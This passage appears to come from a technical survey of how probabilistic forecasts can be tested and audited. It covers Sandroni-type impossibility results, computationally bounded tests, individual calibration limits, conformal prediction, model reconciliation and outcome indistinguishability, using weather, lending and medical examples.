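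Hypothetical forecasts are hard to get from a person, but an auditor can easily get them from a program by rerunning it on invented histories. Even with these forecasts, the impossibility result still holds for tests with a deadline. Pomatto (2021), *Testable forecasts*, restates the result for forecasters who hand over a complete theory, with a probability for every possible history.

### Forecasters with limited computing power

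Sandroni's proof shows that a strategy exists but not that anyone could compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2006) use this gap in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* to build tests that a forecaster with limited computing power cannot always pass.

The simplest construction targets one known program. The tester runs the program in advance and writes down, for each day, an outcome to which the program gives a probability of 50% or less. Over ten days, the program gives the resulting record a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The tester then fails a forecaster only if exactly this record occurs and she gave it a probability below, say, 1%. An expert who knows the true probabilities has less than a 1% chance of failing, because she fails only if a record with a true probability below 1% occurs. The program fails whenever the record occurs. A more elaborate version works against all programs with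 a given running time, but the tester needs more time than the programs do.

The *factoring test* needs much less computing power than the forecasters it catches. The tester writes rain as 1 and dry as 0, and reads the record as a number followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the list is correct and, once the number had appeared, she gave that list a probability below ε. Experts pass with probability above 1 − ε for the same reason as before. But to be sure of passing on every record, a forecaster has to give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing continuations at random from her forecasts, which would take about 20 draws on average with ε at 5%. Checking a list of factors takes little time, but finding the factors of a large number is so hard that much of modern cryptography depends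 on that difficulty.

The 2006 version goes further and describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving *PSPACE-hard* problems. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and it includes all of the better-known class NP. The abstract of the published version, Fortnow and Vohra (2009), refers only to "computationally difficult problems" and concludes that an efficient forecaster cannot guarantee that she will fool the test whatever outcomes nature produces. Hu and Shmaya describe the published tests as covering limits on memory as well as time, so the two versions seem to differ more in wording than in substance.

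Both versions rest on assumptions that nobody had proved or refuted as of December 2026. Nobody has published a method for factoring on ordinary computers that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, so a forecaster with one could pass the factoring test. The PSPACE test is safer, because an efficient method for PSPACE-hard problems would also solve every problem in NP efficiently.

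### Two results that seem to conflict

*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) appears to prove the opposite. It assumes that a polynomial-time algorithm generates the weather. It then shows that for every polynomial-time test that experts pass with high probability, some polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing also passes with high probability.

This doesn't contradict the factoring test in its basic form, where Nature can produce the factors of any number, however hard they are to find. But Fortnow and Vohra also describe a Nature that picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and produces weather that spells out the product followed by the two primes. Multiplying is easy, so a polynomial-time program can generate this weather. A forecaster who passed the factoring test on this weather could factor products of random primes, which would break many cryptographic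 systems.

The two results are compatible because they rely on different senses in which Nature can be efficient. The prime-picking Nature can easily generate a whole record because it picks the primes before it reveals their product. Someone who has seen only the product cannot easily calculate the next day's chance of rain, because that requires finding the primes. If the theorem of Chung and colleagues covered a Nature with such secrets, their ignorant forecaster could factor the product. So, assuming factoring is hard, the theorem has to concern a Nature whose daily chance of rain is easy to calculate from the public record. An expert on such weather knows which program to run, but the program needs no more computing power than an ignorant forecaster has.

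In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in a different problem. They construct one efficient simulator that approximates, in a certain sense, every process that a program can generate within a given polynomial time limit. But continuing one of the simulator's sequences from a given beginning is hard if *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the standard candidate is multiplying two primes.

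Hu and Shmaya remove the limits on running time. They construct a test that no computer program can be sure of passing, but that experts pass with high probability if the true chances are rational numbers. The test has no deadline, so it may take arbitrarily long to fail someone. Hu and Shmaya also prove that a forecaster with a device that solves the *halting problem* can pass, without knowledge, any test that experts pass and a program can carry out. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can answer in general.

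Hu and Shmaya note that for every calibration test in the literature, researchers have already found a polynomial-time strategy that passes it without knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting programs is therefore too reassuring for an auditor who uses ordinary tests. Limited computing power stops ignorant forecasters from passing tests designed around hard computational problems, but few auditors are likely to use a test that fails forecasters only when the weather record encodes the factors of a number.

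### Comparing two forecasters

A tester with two forecasters can instead compare which of them gave the higher probability to what happened. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that forecaster gave to each day's actual weather. The ratio of the two products is the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose one of them reports the true probability p each day and the other reports q. The ignorant forecaster's product, divided by the expert's, changes by a factor of q/p if it rains and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected factor is

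$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

so the ignorant forecaster cannot expect to gain on the expert, whatever she says. It follows that her chance of ever being ahead by a factor of 20 is at most 5%. The expert can pull ahead quickly. If the true chance is always 70% and the other forecaster says 50%, the expert leads by a factor of 20 or more after 100 days about nine times in ten.

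Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed a test of this kind in 2008, and Foster and Vohra explain in their survey why Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to it. If an ignorant forecaster knew her rival's method, she would know the test and could prepare for it, but she usually doesn't know the method. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) show that a tester who ignores days when the two forecasts are similar will, with high probability, reach the right verdict within a time that doesn't depend on the true probabilities. They also prove that no test always ranks the correct forecaster higher unless the tester can limit the possible processes to ones she could tell apart with certainty given an infinite record.

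All this assumes that one of the two forecasters is an expert. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if neither knows anything, both can produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify someone who knows the truth. A comparison between two AI systems can therefore show that one is better without showing that either is good.

Instead of passing or failing forecasters, a tester can also offer them a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) looks for contracts that every expert would accept and every ignorant forecaster would refuse. No such contract exists if experts know only which model is correct. One can exist if experts can gather more information after signing, because that makes the contract worth more to them.

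### Restricting the theories an expert may hold

Sandroni's theorem applies to tests that pass an expert whatever the weather is like. Scientists usually assume more about what they study. Pomatto assumes that the tester already accepts a set of possible theories, which he calls a *paradigm*, and rejects any forecast outside it.

Without a paradigm, a forecaster can easily pass even a comparison with a fixed benchmark. Suppose the benchmark assigns 50% on each of ten days, which makes all 1,024 possible records equally likely under it, and the forecaster passes if she gave the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark did. She can pick one record at random, declare it impossible, and spread the probability evenly over the other 1,023, which makes each of them slightly more likely under her theory than under the benchmark. She fails only if the record she picked occurs, and the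 chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

The trick fails if everyone accepts that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the other days, and only the size of that chance is in dispute. A theory with one impossible record doesn't have this form, so the forecaster has to name a single number. Pomatto's test compares her with an imaginary observer who starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then learns from the weather. She passes if the record was more likely under her theory than under the observer's predictions.

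A forecaster who correctly says the chance of rain is 70% passes if it rains on roughly 663 to 737 of 1,000 days, which happens about 99% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing has to guess. Suppose the true chance is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. Then every total from 0 to 1,000 rainy days is equally likely, and even the best guess, 50%, passes for only 81 of the 1,001 totals, so her chance of passing is at most about 8%, even if she randomizes among guesses. It follows that, whatever her strategy, there is some true chance of rain at which she passes at most about 8% of the time.

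Pomatto's general condition uses the *total-variation distance* between two theories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A paradigm is testable if and only if, for every ε > 0, some weighted average of its theories (or of their limits) is at a distance of at least 1 − ε from every theory in the paradigm. In Sandroni's proof, the ignorant forecaster passes by reporting the average of the processes that Nature might choose. In a testable paradigm, the tester would reject that average, and the forecaster is not allowed to report anything close to it. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing experts, no test is harder to game than a suitable likelihood-ratio test.

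The condition holds for *Markov* processes, where tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather. It fails for some assumptions that look equally reasonable. For example, a tester may believe that a standard model is roughly right and allow only theories within a fixed distance of it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the standard model is itself allowed, the paradigm is untestable, however small the distance. A paradigm can also be wrong, in which case the tester rejects a true expert without looking at her record. Allowing more theories reduces that risk, but a paradigm that allows every theory is untestable.

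### Predictions fixed in advance

Many AI systems make all their predictions before anyone sees an outcome, as when a hospital's program scores 1,000 patients in one day. Such a system cannot use Foster and Vohra's strategy, which depends on correcting earlier errors. If the event happens to every patient, the program's calibration error is the average of 1 − p over its predictions p. If it happens to none, the error is the average of p. The two errors add up to 100 percentage points, so a program that knows nothing about the patients cannot guarantee an expected error below 50 points, even if it randomizes its predictions.

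Requiring all predictions in advance also makes the test harder for experts. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether it rains every day this season or never. The chance of rain is 50% for each day, so an expert predicts 50% throughout, and her calibration error is 50 points. If she could update her forecasts, she would know after the first day whether it would rain for the rest of the season. The auditor therefore has to assume that the outcomes are independent, or nearly so.

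With that assumption, lists of fixed predictions meet Pomatto's condition for a testable paradigm. Anyone who submits a list commits to an expected total, as with the single number in the rain example, and someone who knew nothing would have to guess that total. But someone who knows only the overall rate can get the total right by predicting that rate for everyone. Passing this test therefore shows that the system knows at least the overall rate, which it could have learned from its training data.

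A system can be adaptive even if its developers never change the underlying model. A language model that answers forecasting questions in order, with earlier results in its prompt, has the feedback that Foster and Vohra's strategy requires. A risk tool also has this feedback if its developer corrects its scores every month to match recent outcomes. Enough corrections of the right kind would make even a random number generator's output calibrated.

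Such corrections can also improve a system that does know something. Hart describes *calibeating*, a method that turns any forecast into a new one whose Brier score is guaranteed to be better by the old forecast's calibration error. To find out what the model contributes, an auditor can withhold outcomes until the model has answered every question. Where that isn't practical, the auditor can give the same feedback to a simple forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the subject and compare the two scores.

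## A lender whose applicants are all different: probabilities for single cases

A good score over thousands of loans can show that a bank's model predicts defaults better than a simple rule. But a borrower who pays a higher interest rate because the model gave her a 20% chance of defaulting wants to know whether that number is right for her. No other applicant has the same file, and she will repay this loan or default on it only once.

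The bank could look up how often people like her default, but the rate depends on which traits it matches. Suppose 3% of borrowers her age default, 9% of self-employed borrowers, and 20% of self-employed borrowers who have recently moved house. She belongs to all three groups, and all three frequencies are accurate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the *reference class problem*. Matching on every fact in her file doesn't solve it, because then she is the only person in the group.

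Dawid thinks "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, and suggests treating risk as relative to the information a forecaster uses. If the bank knows only which of nine risk categories each applicant falls into, its forecasts will stay calibrated within each category only if they match that category's default rate. With more information, the right number for the same person changes. He also shows that if two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge over an infinite sequence. But either forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still be calibrated, so this result doesn't determine the risk of any one applicant.

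Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a method that reduces a situation to some chosen features and turns those into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, for example, the number presumably described women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen also explains why a lender can accept probabilities that describe groups. If the bank makes 1,000 loans with equal stakes, predicts a 4% chance of default for each, and 40 borrowers default, it makes the profit it expected regardless of which 40 they are, although that does matter to the borrowers.

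### Why no test can confirm a forecast for each applicant

Zhao, Ma and Ermon prove in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that outcomes can't give the borrower the assurance she wants. Their theorem is about forecasts of a number, such as a credit score. The forecaster gives a full probability distribution for each applicant, and the auditor records the percentile at which the actual outcome falls. If the distribution is right for that applicant, this percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster's error for the applicant is the average gap between the cumulative curve of the percentile's actual distribution and that of the uniform distribution. *Individual calibration* requires this error to be zero for every applicant, or at least small for most of them.

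The forecaster in the theorem is *deterministic*, meaning that it always gives the same forecast for the same file. A *verifier* is any procedure that examines the forecaster and a sample of outcomes and answers yes or no. Suppose that no single file has a positive probability of turning up, and that the verifier says yes to the forecaster with some probability κ greater than zero. Then there is another world, with the same mix of applicants, in which both of these hold:

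- The forecaster's error is at least 1/4 for essentially every applicant.
- The verifier still says yes with probability at least κ.

The proof has three steps:

1. For every possible file, draw an outcome in advance from that file's true distribution and write it down. This creates a new world in which the file completely determines the outcome.
2. Compare samples from the two worlds. In the original world, chance decides each outcome when the applicant turns up. In the new one, chance decided it beforehand. Since no file repeats, the sample uses each draw only once, and it makes no difference when the draw took place. So a sample from a randomly written world has exactly the same distribution as a sample from the original.
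3. It follows that the verifier's probability of saying yes, averaged over all the worlds that chance could have written, is κ. At least one of those worlds must be at or above the average.

In a written world, an applicant's outcome is fixed, so it always falls at the same percentile c of her forecast. The distance between a single point c and the uniform distribution is

$$\int_0^c r\,dr + \int_c^1 (1-r)\,dr = \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}.$$

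This is smallest, at 1/4, when c is one half. The same three steps work for yes-or-no outcomes, because a forecast of 20% is wrong for every borrower whose repayment or default was settled in advance.

The migraine example needed a random draw of people to make its two worlds match. Here a single fixed world is enough, although which one depends on the verifier. Such worlds are common. If the verifier accepts the forecaster 95% of the time in the original world, it also does so more than half the time in at least 90% of the written worlds, weighted by their chance of being drawn. The argument barely changes if files can repeat. With 10 billion equally likely files, a sample of 1,000 would contain a repeat with a probability of only about 0.005%, and the verifier's chance of accepting the forecaster could fall by no more than that.

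Learning an individually calibrated forecaster is impossible for the same reason. If a training method guaranteed individual calibration in every world, running it would verify that the resulting forecaster was individually calibrated. But the method receives the same kind of data in the original world and in the written ones, so it will tend to return the same forecasters, which can't be right about individuals in both.

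Limiting the audit to large groups doesn't help if the auditor wants a guarantee for every large group. In a written world, some applicants' outcomes are above the median the forecaster predicted for them, and the rest are below. One of these groups contains at least half the population, and Zhao and colleagues show that the forecaster's error on it is at least 1/8. The auditor cannot identify this group from the files alone.

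### Ranges instead of single numbers

The bank could express its uncertainty as a range. Suppose it predicts each applicant's income next year and wants its ranges to contain the true figure 95% of the time. A method called *conformal prediction* can guarantee this on average, assuming only that past and future applicants come from the same population. In a simple version, the bank fits a model to half its data, measures the model's errors on the other half, and makes every range wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that such ranges could be wrong for everyone under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

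If a method guarantees 95% coverage for each individual file in every population, its ranges must have infinite average length for almost every file that never repeats. Barber and colleagues therefore study a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of applicants. The bank can meet it crudely by giving every applicant a 99.5% range. At most 0.5% of ranges then miss, so even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up a tenth of applicants, that group's miss rate is at most 5%.

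They prove that no method can do much better than this crude one. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges have to be at least 43% longer than ordinary 95% ranges, and 78% longer to protect every group that makes up 1% of applicants. The bank can still get useful ranges if it names a limited set of groups in advance.

Since default is a yes-or-no outcome, the bank might prefer to give a range for each applicant's probability of default. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, requires only that the range contain the true probability for 95% of applicants, on average over samples. She proves that, if no two applicants have identical files, any method that guarantees this in every population must also produce ranges that contain the *outcome*, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. This is again because every applicant's true probability might be 0 or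 1.

The ranges are therefore very wide, however much data the bank has. If every applicant's true probability is 4%, a 95% range must have an average width of at least 40 percentage points. If the true probability is 50%, the minimum average width is 95 points, which is no better than giving a range of 0% to 100% nineteen times out of twenty and an empty range otherwise. With the same data, the bank could measure the overall default rate to within a fraction of a point. Later work has not removed these limits. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes them as fundamental and discusses relaxed guarantees instead.

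### What smoothness buys and costs

All these results require a guarantee that holds in every possible population. A bank can learn more from its data if it assumes that people with similar files have similar risks. That assumption rules out worlds in which near-identical applicants have unrelated, predetermined outcomes, and it lets the bank estimate a borrower's risk from the outcomes of borrowers with similar files.

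The number of past borrowers a lender needs to estimate an applicant's risk depends on how many features each file contains. If the risk changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the file, then according to Barber the typical error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where n is the number of past borrowers and d the number of features. Ignoring constants, an error of 10 percentage points requires 1,000 borrowers with one feature, 10 million with five, and a trillion with ten. The lender needs fewer if the features are so closely related that the files vary in only a few ways.

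With stronger assumptions, the bank needs fewer borrowers. If the risk follows a logistic curve with ten coefficients, about 1,000 are enough for the same error. But if the true curve has some other shape, the bank's confidence intervals will be wrong, and more data will make them narrower without correcting them. Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are usually hard to verify. Statisticians have also proved that the bank can't assume very little smoothness to be safe and still get a shorter interval for a given file if the risk turns out to be smoother.

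### Forecasts that include a random draw

The impossibility theorem applies to deterministic forecasters, so Zhao and colleagues let the forecaster randomize. For example, a forecaster could toss a coin for each applicant and predict a median credit score of either plus or minus one million. For every applicant, the true score is below the predicted median exactly half the time. The errors no longer consistently favour or harm anyone, because the coin decides their direction.

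The full method does this for every percentile. The forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and tries to give a distribution in which the applicant's actual outcome falls at percentile r. If r is 0.9, the forecast should be too low, with 90% of the distribution below the outcome. An auditor who knows r can check this with only one outcome per applicant. With 1,000 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of misses is no more than about 4 percentage points above the observed rate.

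A low rate of misses implies individual calibration for most applicants. For example, if the outcome lands within 0.05 of the intended percentile in 98% of cases, the theorem guarantees that the forecaster's error is at most 0.15 for at least 81% of applicants. An auditor can therefore verify this version of individual calibration from outcomes.

However, a forecaster can achieve individual calibration while ignoring the applicant. Zhao and colleagues give an example that amounts to a bell curve with a standard deviation of, say, a million points, whose centre depends only on r. If r is 0.9, the centre is about 1.28 million points below zero, and any credit score between 0 and 1,000 falls at almost exactly the 90th percentile. This forecaster is almost perfectly individually calibrated, but its forecasts contain no information about the applicant.

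The guarantee also disappears if someone averages the random forecasts. A borrower might ask the bank to run its model 100 times and report the average, so that her rate doesn't depend on a lucky draw. She would then get a deterministic forecast, and the impossibility theorem would apply again. The auditor has verified a property of the forecaster's randomization, and the borrower can't learn her risk from it.

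A useful forecaster must therefore also be *sharp*, meaning its distributions are narrow. Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks on a weighted mixture of two goals, hitting the intended percentile and giving the actual outcome a high probability. A forecaster can be both sharp and individually calibrated only if the file nearly determines the outcome. When outcomes are noisy, a forecast has to be very wide to put every likely outcome near the same percentile. The method also doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes such as default, which have no natural percentiles.

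In one experiment, the networks predicted crime rates from neighbourhood features. Putting more weight on the first goal almost always reduced the calibration error on the worst group containing 20% of the test data, but made the forecasts less sharp. It had a similar effect on groups that people could recognize, such as neighbourhoods above the median on some feature. Among these groups, the standard network did worst on neighbourhoods with an above-median share of Black residents. Ordinary recalibration after training improved average calibration but did little for the worst groups.

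The other experiment simulated a bank. Each applicant had a credit-worthiness score, and the bank approved anyone whose forecast gave at most a 25% chance of a score below its threshold. The bank breaks even at 25% if a good loan earns 1 unit and a bad one costs 3. A bank whose forecasts are calibrated only on average is safe as long as its applicants are typical of the population. If the only applicants are people it would wrongly approve, it loses 3 units on each of them.

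With individually calibrated random forecasts, each unqualified applicant has at most a 25% chance of approval, so the bank loses at most 0.75 units per applicant. Zhao and colleagues' proof supports a 25% limit only on the share of *applicants* whom the bank wrongly approves. They describe it as a limit on the share of *approvals* that go to unqualified people, but that share would be 100% if nobody qualified applied.

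In the simulation, the random forecasts earned the bank less than standard ones when customers applied at random, and more when customers applied only if they expected to gain. But the set-up favoured the random forecasts. The original data recorded only whether borrowers became delinquent, so the researchers trained a classifier on the data and used its predicted probability, plus a little noise, as each customer's "true" score. Each customer's file therefore almost determined the score, and randomizing reduces sharpness least in that case.

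### When two models disagree

Banks and hospitals usually have many plausible models available, and these can give very different probabilities for the same person. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The models differed in statistical method, how the features were measured, and which hospital's patients they were trained on. Each model estimated the risk for the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for the patient whose estimates varied most.

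The models did well by the usual measures, ranking a patient with cancer above one without it about 92% of the time on average. More data from the same source reduced only the disagreement caused by differences in the training sample. With the method and hospital held fixed, the average span fell from 22 points with 400 cases to 4 points with 10,000. The choice of method, measurements and hospital accounted for most of the remaining disagreement. At a treatment threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient's treatment.

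Roth and colleagues argue that nobody has to accept such a stand-off between equally good models, because the disagreement itself shows where to test them. Suppose a bank has outcomes for 10,000 borrowers that neither of its two models used in training. The models agree about 8,000 of them and disagree about the rest:

| Group | Model A | Model B | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 300 |
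| Second 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 300 |

The two models have the same Brier score, so overall accuracy gives the bank no reason to prefer either one. But they can't both be right about the first group, and the outcomes show that model A is wrong there, since it is off by 20 points and the standard error is about 1.4. The bank corrects A by adding 20 points to its prediction for everyone in that group. This lowers A's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, or 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The same correction to B in the second group lowers its score by the same amount. Both models now predict 30% for all 2,000 borrowers.

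The general argument is similar. Suppose two models differ by more than ε on a fraction α of cases. The auditor splits those cases into two groups according to which model is higher. At least one group contains a fraction α/2 or more of all cases, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε. The event's actual frequency in that group must then be at least ε/2 away from one of the averages. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least αε²/8. The auditor repeats this until the models differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases, which must happen eventually because a Brier score can't go below zero.

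To bring disagreements of more than 5 points down to about 5% of cases, the bank needs on the order of 400 times the data it would need to measure the default rate of a single group of that size with the same precision, ignoring logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues consider this requirement small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many features the files contain. The bank would still need far more cases than the 100 test patients in the cancer study, where the standard error for a group of 20 would be about 11 points.

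Reconciliation and the impossibility theorem are compatible because reconciliation uses outcomes only to measure group averages. As in the migraine example, the agreed 30% would fit the outcomes just as well if 600 of the 2,000 borrowers were certain to default and the rest certain to repay. Roth and colleagues state that their method guarantees agreement, not truth.

A third model could also show that A and B are wrong even though they agree. Suppose model C gives 50% to the 1,000 of these borrowers with short credit histories and 10% to the other 1,000. Its average is also 30%. If 500 borrowers in the first group and 100 in the second defaulted, the outcomes refute both A and B, and the bank has to correct them again. Roth and colleagues show that the number of such challenges a single set of outcomes can handle grows exponentially with the size of the set. But the bank can't make these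 corrections until someone proposes the better model.

Two models that agree for most people can also disagree widely about small groups. If they differ by more than 1 point for at most 1% of people, their averages for a group containing a tenth of the population can still differ by up to 11 points. For a group containing 1% of people, the guarantee doesn't limit the difference at all. Even small differences matter if a bank's cutoff falls between the two predictions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best decision for each person as well as on the probabilities.

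The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one called Kasey and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that, because there are few such people, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. A borrower about whom the models agree would get no such help, although their prediction may be just as wrong for her.

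## A medical board reviewing survival predictions: outcome indistinguishability

Outcomes can't show that a probability is right for one person, so Dwork and colleagues set a different goal, adapted from cryptography. Nobody with limited computing power should be able to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's probabilities.

In the paper's example, a medical board reviews a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives files on past patients, each with a five-year outcome. Either all the outcomes are real, or a computer drew them from the program's probabilities, so that a patient with a prediction of 70% had a 70% chance of being listed as a survivor. The board has to work out whether the outcomes are real. If it can't, it has no evidence against the program's probabilities, whatever each patient's true chance of survival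 was.

A *distinguisher* is an algorithm A that reads a patient's file i and an outcome o and answers 1 ("accept") or 0. Let $o_i^*$ be the real outcome and $\tilde o_i$ an outcome drawn from the prediction $\tilde p_i$. A predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* (OI) for a class of distinguishers, with margin ε, if every A in the class meets the condition

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(i,o_i^*;\tilde p)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

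The left-hand side is the distinguisher's *advantage*. The patients come from the same population in both cases, so only the outcomes can give the simulation away. The $\tilde p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access to the program the distinguisher has. Dwork and colleagues define four levels:

- **No access.** The board sees only the file and the outcome.
- **Sample access.** It also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
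- **Oracle access.** It can also ask for the program's prediction for any other patient, real or invented.
- **Code access.** It can read the program itself.

The two lower levels are equivalent to checking groups of patients. Oracle and code access allow stronger checks, and the predictor may have to be far larger to pass them.

### One group and one distinguisher

Suppose 20% of the patients have diabetes. The program gives them an average survival chance of 30%, but 45% of them survive. One distinguisher accepts a file if the patient has diabetes and survived. It accepts 0.2 × 0.45 = 9% of files with real outcomes and 0.2 × 0.30 = 6% of files with simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.03. For any distinguisher that accepts only the survivors in one group, the advantage is the group's share of patients times the error in the group's average prediction.

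The board can therefore learn very little from a single file. In a sample of n files, the share that the distinguisher accepts has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, so the board needs on the order of 1/ε² files to detect an advantage of ε. For an advantage of 0.03, it needs about 1,100 files. If the group were only 1% of patients, the same 15-point error would give an advantage of 0.0015, and the board would need about 440,000 files.

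This rule overstates how much data small groups need. It assumes the largest possible chance variation, and a rate below 1% varies much less than that. The board can get a better estimate by counting only the patients in the group. With 100 of them, the standard error is about 5 points, so a 15-point error is three standard errors. To include about 100 patients from the group, the board needs a sample of 500 if the group's share is 20% and 10,000 if it is 1%. The smaller group therefore needs 20 times as much data, not the 400 times that the rule implies.

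The board can use the same files to check many groups, because the number of files it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Under the standard bound, checking a million groups to the same precision takes about five times as many files as checking one.

The definition considers one file at a time, but a board would probably compare files with each other. Dwork and colleagues show that comparing files helps only to a limited extent, at least if the board can query the program and has some real files of its own. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of ε on a batch of m files. Replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, changes its acceptance rate by ε in total, or an average of ε/m per replacement. A distinguisher that sees only one file and fills in the rest of the batch itself therefore has an advantage of at least ε/m.

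### Multi-accuracy and multicalibration

A predictor is *multi-accurate* for a collection of groups if its average prediction in each group is within some error α of the group's actual frequency. The diabetes example shows how to turn a group into a distinguisher. Conversely, every no-access distinguisher defines two groups: the patients it would accept if they survived, and the patients it would accept if they died.

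For example, a distinguisher might accept survivors over 80 and patients under 40 who died. Suppose each age group is 10% of patients, and the program underestimates survival by 5 points in the older group and overestimates it by 5 points in the younger one. Each error adds 0.005 to the distinguisher's advantage, for a total of 0.01. If the program's average prediction is right in both groups, the distinguisher has no advantage.

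Multi-accuracy and no-access OI are therefore equivalent, apart from some loss of precision. If every group's error is at most ε/2, no distinguisher built from those groups has an advantage above ε. In the other direction, small groups require a much smaller OI margin. To guarantee errors of at most 5 percentage points in every group with at least 1% of patients, the margin has to be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Converting between the two conditions hardly changes the computing power needed, since deciding whether a patient belongs to a group takes about as much work as running the matching distinguisher.

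Multi-accuracy can miss large errors. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, and the program predicts 0% for half of them and 100% for the rest, in a pattern with no simple description. Its average prediction is then about right in every simple group. A board that sees the predictions can detect the errors by looking for files in which the outcome contradicts the prediction, since these make up half the real files and none of the simulated ones.

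*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, rules out such a program by requiring calibration within every group. Among diabetic patients with a prediction of 30%, about 30% must survive, and the same must hold for every other prediction and every other group in the collection. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to sample-access OI, again with some loss. The matching distinguisher accepts a file if the patient is in the group, has a particular prediction (after rounding), and survived.

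The loss is larger this time because each group splits into thin slices, one for each prediction. Suppose the program rounds its predictions to ten values, the smallest group is 20% of patients, and the board wants errors of at most 10 points. The definition excludes any slice that holds less than 1% of its group, so the smallest slice it covers could be 0.2% of all patients. An error of 10 points there gives an advantage of 0.0002, so the margin has to be that small.

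Gopalan and Hu treat ordinary calibration as the case of outcome indistinguishability in which the board sees each prediction and outcome but not the patient's file. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs of prediction and real outcome have the same distribution as the pairs of prediction and simulated outcome. Measures of calibration error differ in which tests the board can use to tell the two kinds of pairs apart. ECE allows any function of the prediction, while Cutoff Calibration Error allows only intervals of predictions.

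Gopalan and Hu also report that if a predictor is multicalibrated for a rich enough collection of groups, people who weigh errors differently can all use it, and each will do about as well as they would with the best rule in a benchmark class. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this.

### Auditing and updating

Dwork and colleagues prove that predictors satisfying OI always exist, by giving a procedure that builds one:

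1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. Use patients with known outcomes to estimate Δ for each distinguisher, which is its acceptance rate on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones.
3. If no Δ is larger than ε in either direction, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a distinguisher A whose Δ is too large and add $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,[A(i,1)-A(i,0)]$ to each patient's prediction, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Then return to step 2.

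The bracket is 1 for patients whom A accepts only if they survived, −1 for those it accepts only if they died, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. In the diabetes example, Δ is 0.03, so the first update raises the predictions for diabetic patients by 1.5 points, from an average of 30% to 31.5%. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. If the margin is 0.01, the distinguisher stops succeeding after 11 updates, when the error has fallen from 15 points to just under 5.

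The procedure has to stop because every update moves the predictions closer to $p^*$ on average. Write δ for the bracket. The mean of $(p^*-\tilde p)\,\delta$ over all patients is exactly Δ, and δ² is never more than 1. The update therefore lowers the mean squared distance to $p^*$ by at least

$$\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-\tilde p)\,\delta\big]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]\;\ge\;\Delta^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}=\frac{3\Delta^2}{4}.$$

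Predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared distance from $p^*$ of at most 1/4, and the distance can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) updates. That is 370 for a margin of 0.03 and about 3,300 for 0.01. Nobody can observe the distance to $p^*$, but each update lowers the expected Brier score by the same amount, because the score is that distance plus outcome noise that doesn't change. Roth and colleagues use nearly the same argument to reconcile two models, with a second model in place of the successful distinguisher.

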